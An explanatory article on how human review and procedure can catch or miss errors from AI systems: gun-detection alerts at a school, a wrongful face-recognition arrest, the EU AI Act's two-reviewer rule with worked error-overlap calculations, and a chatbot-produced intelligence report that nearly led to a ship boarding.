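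Another company's scanners better illustrate the trade-off between missed weapons and false alarms. In October 2022, a student in Utica, New York, was stabbed with a knife that the school's Evolv scanner had missed. The district then made the scanner more sensitive, which doubled the rate of false alarms, according to the US Federal Trade Commission. Gizmodo also cites a trial of Evolv scanners at a New York hospital, where more than 85% of alerts were false and another 14% concerned law enforcement officers. In a 30-day test in the subway, the scanners found 12 knives and no guns and raised 118 false alarms, so about one alert in 11 was for a weapon.

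Omnilert says it sends anything that could be a gun for review because missing a real one is the worst outcome. That is reasonable if the review stops false alarms from going further, since each one then takes the reviewers a minute or two. At Kenwood, four students faced armed officers because of an alert that reviewers had already identified as false, so the fault lay mainly in what happened after the review. Raising the threshold enough to prevent that would have been a poor remedy, since the reviewers might then also have missed a real gun because the system never sent it to them.

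### A wrong face match and five months in jail

Police arrested Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, at gunpoint while she was looking after her four grandchildren. Face-recognition software had wrongly connected her with fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. She spent five months in jail and left on 24 December 2025. Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson, researchers at the University of Virginia, describe the case briefly in Salon. The police at Kenwood had minutes to decide, but the officers who arrested Lipps were not responding to an emergency.

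Lungu and Johnson do not say who checked the match or what other evidence the police had, so it is unclear which safeguard failed. The case does show that evidence of the suspect's location would have been useful. A face match suggests that two pictures show the same person, but it does not place that person in a particular state on a particular day. Payment records, phone records or a witness at home can do that, and their accuracy doesn't depend on how much the suspect resembles the offender.

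Such evidence is particularly important after a search of a large database. If the software compares a picture of the offender with ten million photographs and wrongly matches one innocent person in a million, it will return about ten innocent people, and the offender may not be in the database. Those ten matched because they look like the offender, so a police officer who compares the pictures will also see a resemblance.

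### How well reviewers recognise faces

People's ability to tell faces apart varies widely. A study led by David Dobolyi of the University of Colorado Boulder, published in February 2026, gave a standard face-recognition test to nearly 4,000 people and compared people's judgements of similarity with those of six commercial and open-source systems. According to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), the judgements of people who scored highly on the test were much more likely to match the algorithms' results. Agreement sometimes differed between Black and white faces, but the direction and size of the difference depended on the system.

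Dobolyi concludes that adding a person does not solve the problem by itself, since an average person may be no better than a given model. He recommends measuring how well each reviewer performs, as one would with the software. A police force could test its reviewers this way before letting them confirm matches.

However, the study's main result is about how closely people agree with the software, not how accurate they are. If skilled reviewers see faces much as the software does, they may confirm its correct matches well but still accept its most convincing mistakes. CU Boulder Today doesn't report how often people rejected the software's wrong matches, which is the rate that matters for a reviewer. A police force should therefore test its reviewers on pairs that its own software has wrongly matched, with correct matches as controls.

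### The European rule on two reviewers

Under Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, at least two people must separately verify and confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before the organisation using the system acts on it. These systems identify people from a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. The reviewers must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule does not cover software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, such as face recognition that unlocks a phone.

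The two-person check does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A country could therefore exempt police searches like the one that led to Lipps. The rule is also not in force yet. It is one of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems.

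Bureau of AI suggests that the principle behind the Act's oversight rules also applies to gun alerts. At Kenwood, though, three people had already reviewed the alert and reached the right answer, so a second reviewer would not have helped. The two-person rule is meant for cases where a reviewer accepts a wrong match.

How much it helps depends on whether the two reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each of them accepts 20% of the software's wrong matches. If their errors are independent, both will accept a wrong match only 4% of the time:

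0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

If they always fail on the same faces, the rate stays at 20%, and the second reviewer is useless.

Real reviewers will probably fall somewhere in between, even if they never speak to each other, because some pairs of faces are harder for everybody. Suppose a quarter of the wrong matches are close lookalikes, which each reviewer accepts 65% of the time, and the rest are easier pairs, which each accepts 5% of the time. Each reviewer still accepts 20% overall. The rate at which both accept is:

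0.25 × 0.65² + 0.75 × 0.05² = 0.1075

This is about 11%, nearly three times the figure for independent errors. The table extends the calculation to a third reviewer.

| Wrong matches that every reviewer accepts | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| A quarter are close lookalikes | 20% | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Errors on the same faces | 20% | 20% | 20% |

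The word "separately" in Article 14(5) protects against the second reviewer seeing the first one's verdict and following it. A lookalike can still fool both reviewers, and catching that error takes different evidence. Suppose a check of records showing where the suspect was replaces the third reviewer, and it exposes 70% of wrong matches however alike the faces are. Then only 3.2% of wrong matches get through, less than half as many as with the third reviewer, even though the records check alone misses more wrong matches than any of the reviewers does.

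Requiring two confirmations also loses some correct matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of them, between 10% and 19% will be lost, depending on how much the reviewers' errors overlap. This loss may be acceptable when investigators can look for other evidence, but it is one reason a legislature might call the rule disproportionate at a busy border.

### A false report about a ship's cargo

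In September 2026, CNN reported an AI error that officials stopped just in time. An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii had used a chatbot to examine intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which describes CNN's story, the chatbot combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo. The resulting report claimed the ship was carrying parts linked to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst had used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and the officials who received it treated it as one.

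Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials further along the chain examined the report more closely. They discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the material, an error the analyst had missed, and they called off the operation.

The accounts mention the ship's cargo manifest and signals intelligence, but no photographs or video, so this was not a failure to interpret damaged media. It resembles Kenwood in that the standard format removed the signs that a chatbot had done the analysis, much as the words "with a weapon" left out the principal's doubt. The outcome differed because the officials who found the error were able to halt the operation itself.

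The story depends on CNN's anonymous sources. Hindustan Times and an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), both repeat CNN's account, so neither confirms it independently. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used.

### Designs that keep a cancelled alert cancelled

A safer gun-alert system would show a new alert only to the reviewers, and would notify the principal and the police only after a reviewer had validated it. At Kenwood, the principal would not have received the picture, because the reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes.

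Waiting for the review delays the police when the gun is real. The first officer reached Kenwood six minutes after the principal's call, and with the wait the response might have taken eight. People can die in those two minutes. The school could lock its outer doors in the meantime, since a short lockdown does far less harm than a mistaken armed response. The system also needs a rule for alerts that nobody reviews, because sending no police is a sensible default after a cancellation but not when the only reviewer is away from the desk. If the first reviewer has not responded within, say, 30 seconds, the alert could go to a second reviewer, and after another 30 seconds to the police, clearly marked as unreviewed.

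If other people do need to see alerts early, they should all look at one shared record instead of receiving separate copies. The message would contain only a link to a page showing the alert's current status. When a reviewer cancels the alert, the picture would disappear from that page or be covered by a large notice, even on a phone where somebody had already enlarged it. The inspector general's recommendation to use the app would partly achieve this by letting everyone view alerts in the same format, but a better display would not prevent a user from calling the police.

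A screenshot can also be passed on outside any shared record, so the last check has to be at the police station. Each alert could have a number, and a dispatcher who receives a report based on an Omnilert picture would look up the number, or call the school system's safety office, before sending armed officers. If the cancellation arrives after officers have left, the dispatcher has to radio all of them and get an acknowledgement from each. An automatic text to ten people in the department is not enough, because none of them has to reply.

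A binding cancellation should apply only to the evidence the reviewers examined. A teacher who sees a gun in a student's hand must be able to call the police, regardless of what the software detected or the safety office decided. Someone who disagrees with the reviewers about the same picture should contact them, and they can reopen the alert for everyone at once. This requires a phone line that someone always answers. The principal told investigators she had tried to reach safety staff, and a prompt answer might have settled the matter.

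Before an armed response, the procedure should also require evidence other than the flagged image, if it is quickly available, such as video from before and after the frame, a second camera, or a staff member who can see the student from a safe distance. According to the lawsuit, Allen's coach had given him the Doritos, so a call to the coach might have explained the object. For a face match, where there is usually more time, the police should have to establish where the suspect was at the time of the crime before they ask for an arrest.

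The inspector general recommends training twice a year, and the students also want training improved. Such training is worthwhile, but it relies on every recipient remembering the procedure under pressure. Bureau of AI instead recommends testing the whole chain with a scenario in which reviewers cancel an alert and a second person acts on the original. Testers could send a picture of a harmless object through the live system, let the reviewers cancel the alert, and have a principal who knows about the test report the original alert by phone. The drill passes if the dispatcher finds the cancellation and sends nobody. A supervisor beside the dispatcher has to be ready to block any real dispatch.

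The same drill also needs a control in which the picture shows a realistic replica gun and the reviewers should validate the alert. Without this control, a police station that had learned to dismiss every Omnilert call would pass the drill.
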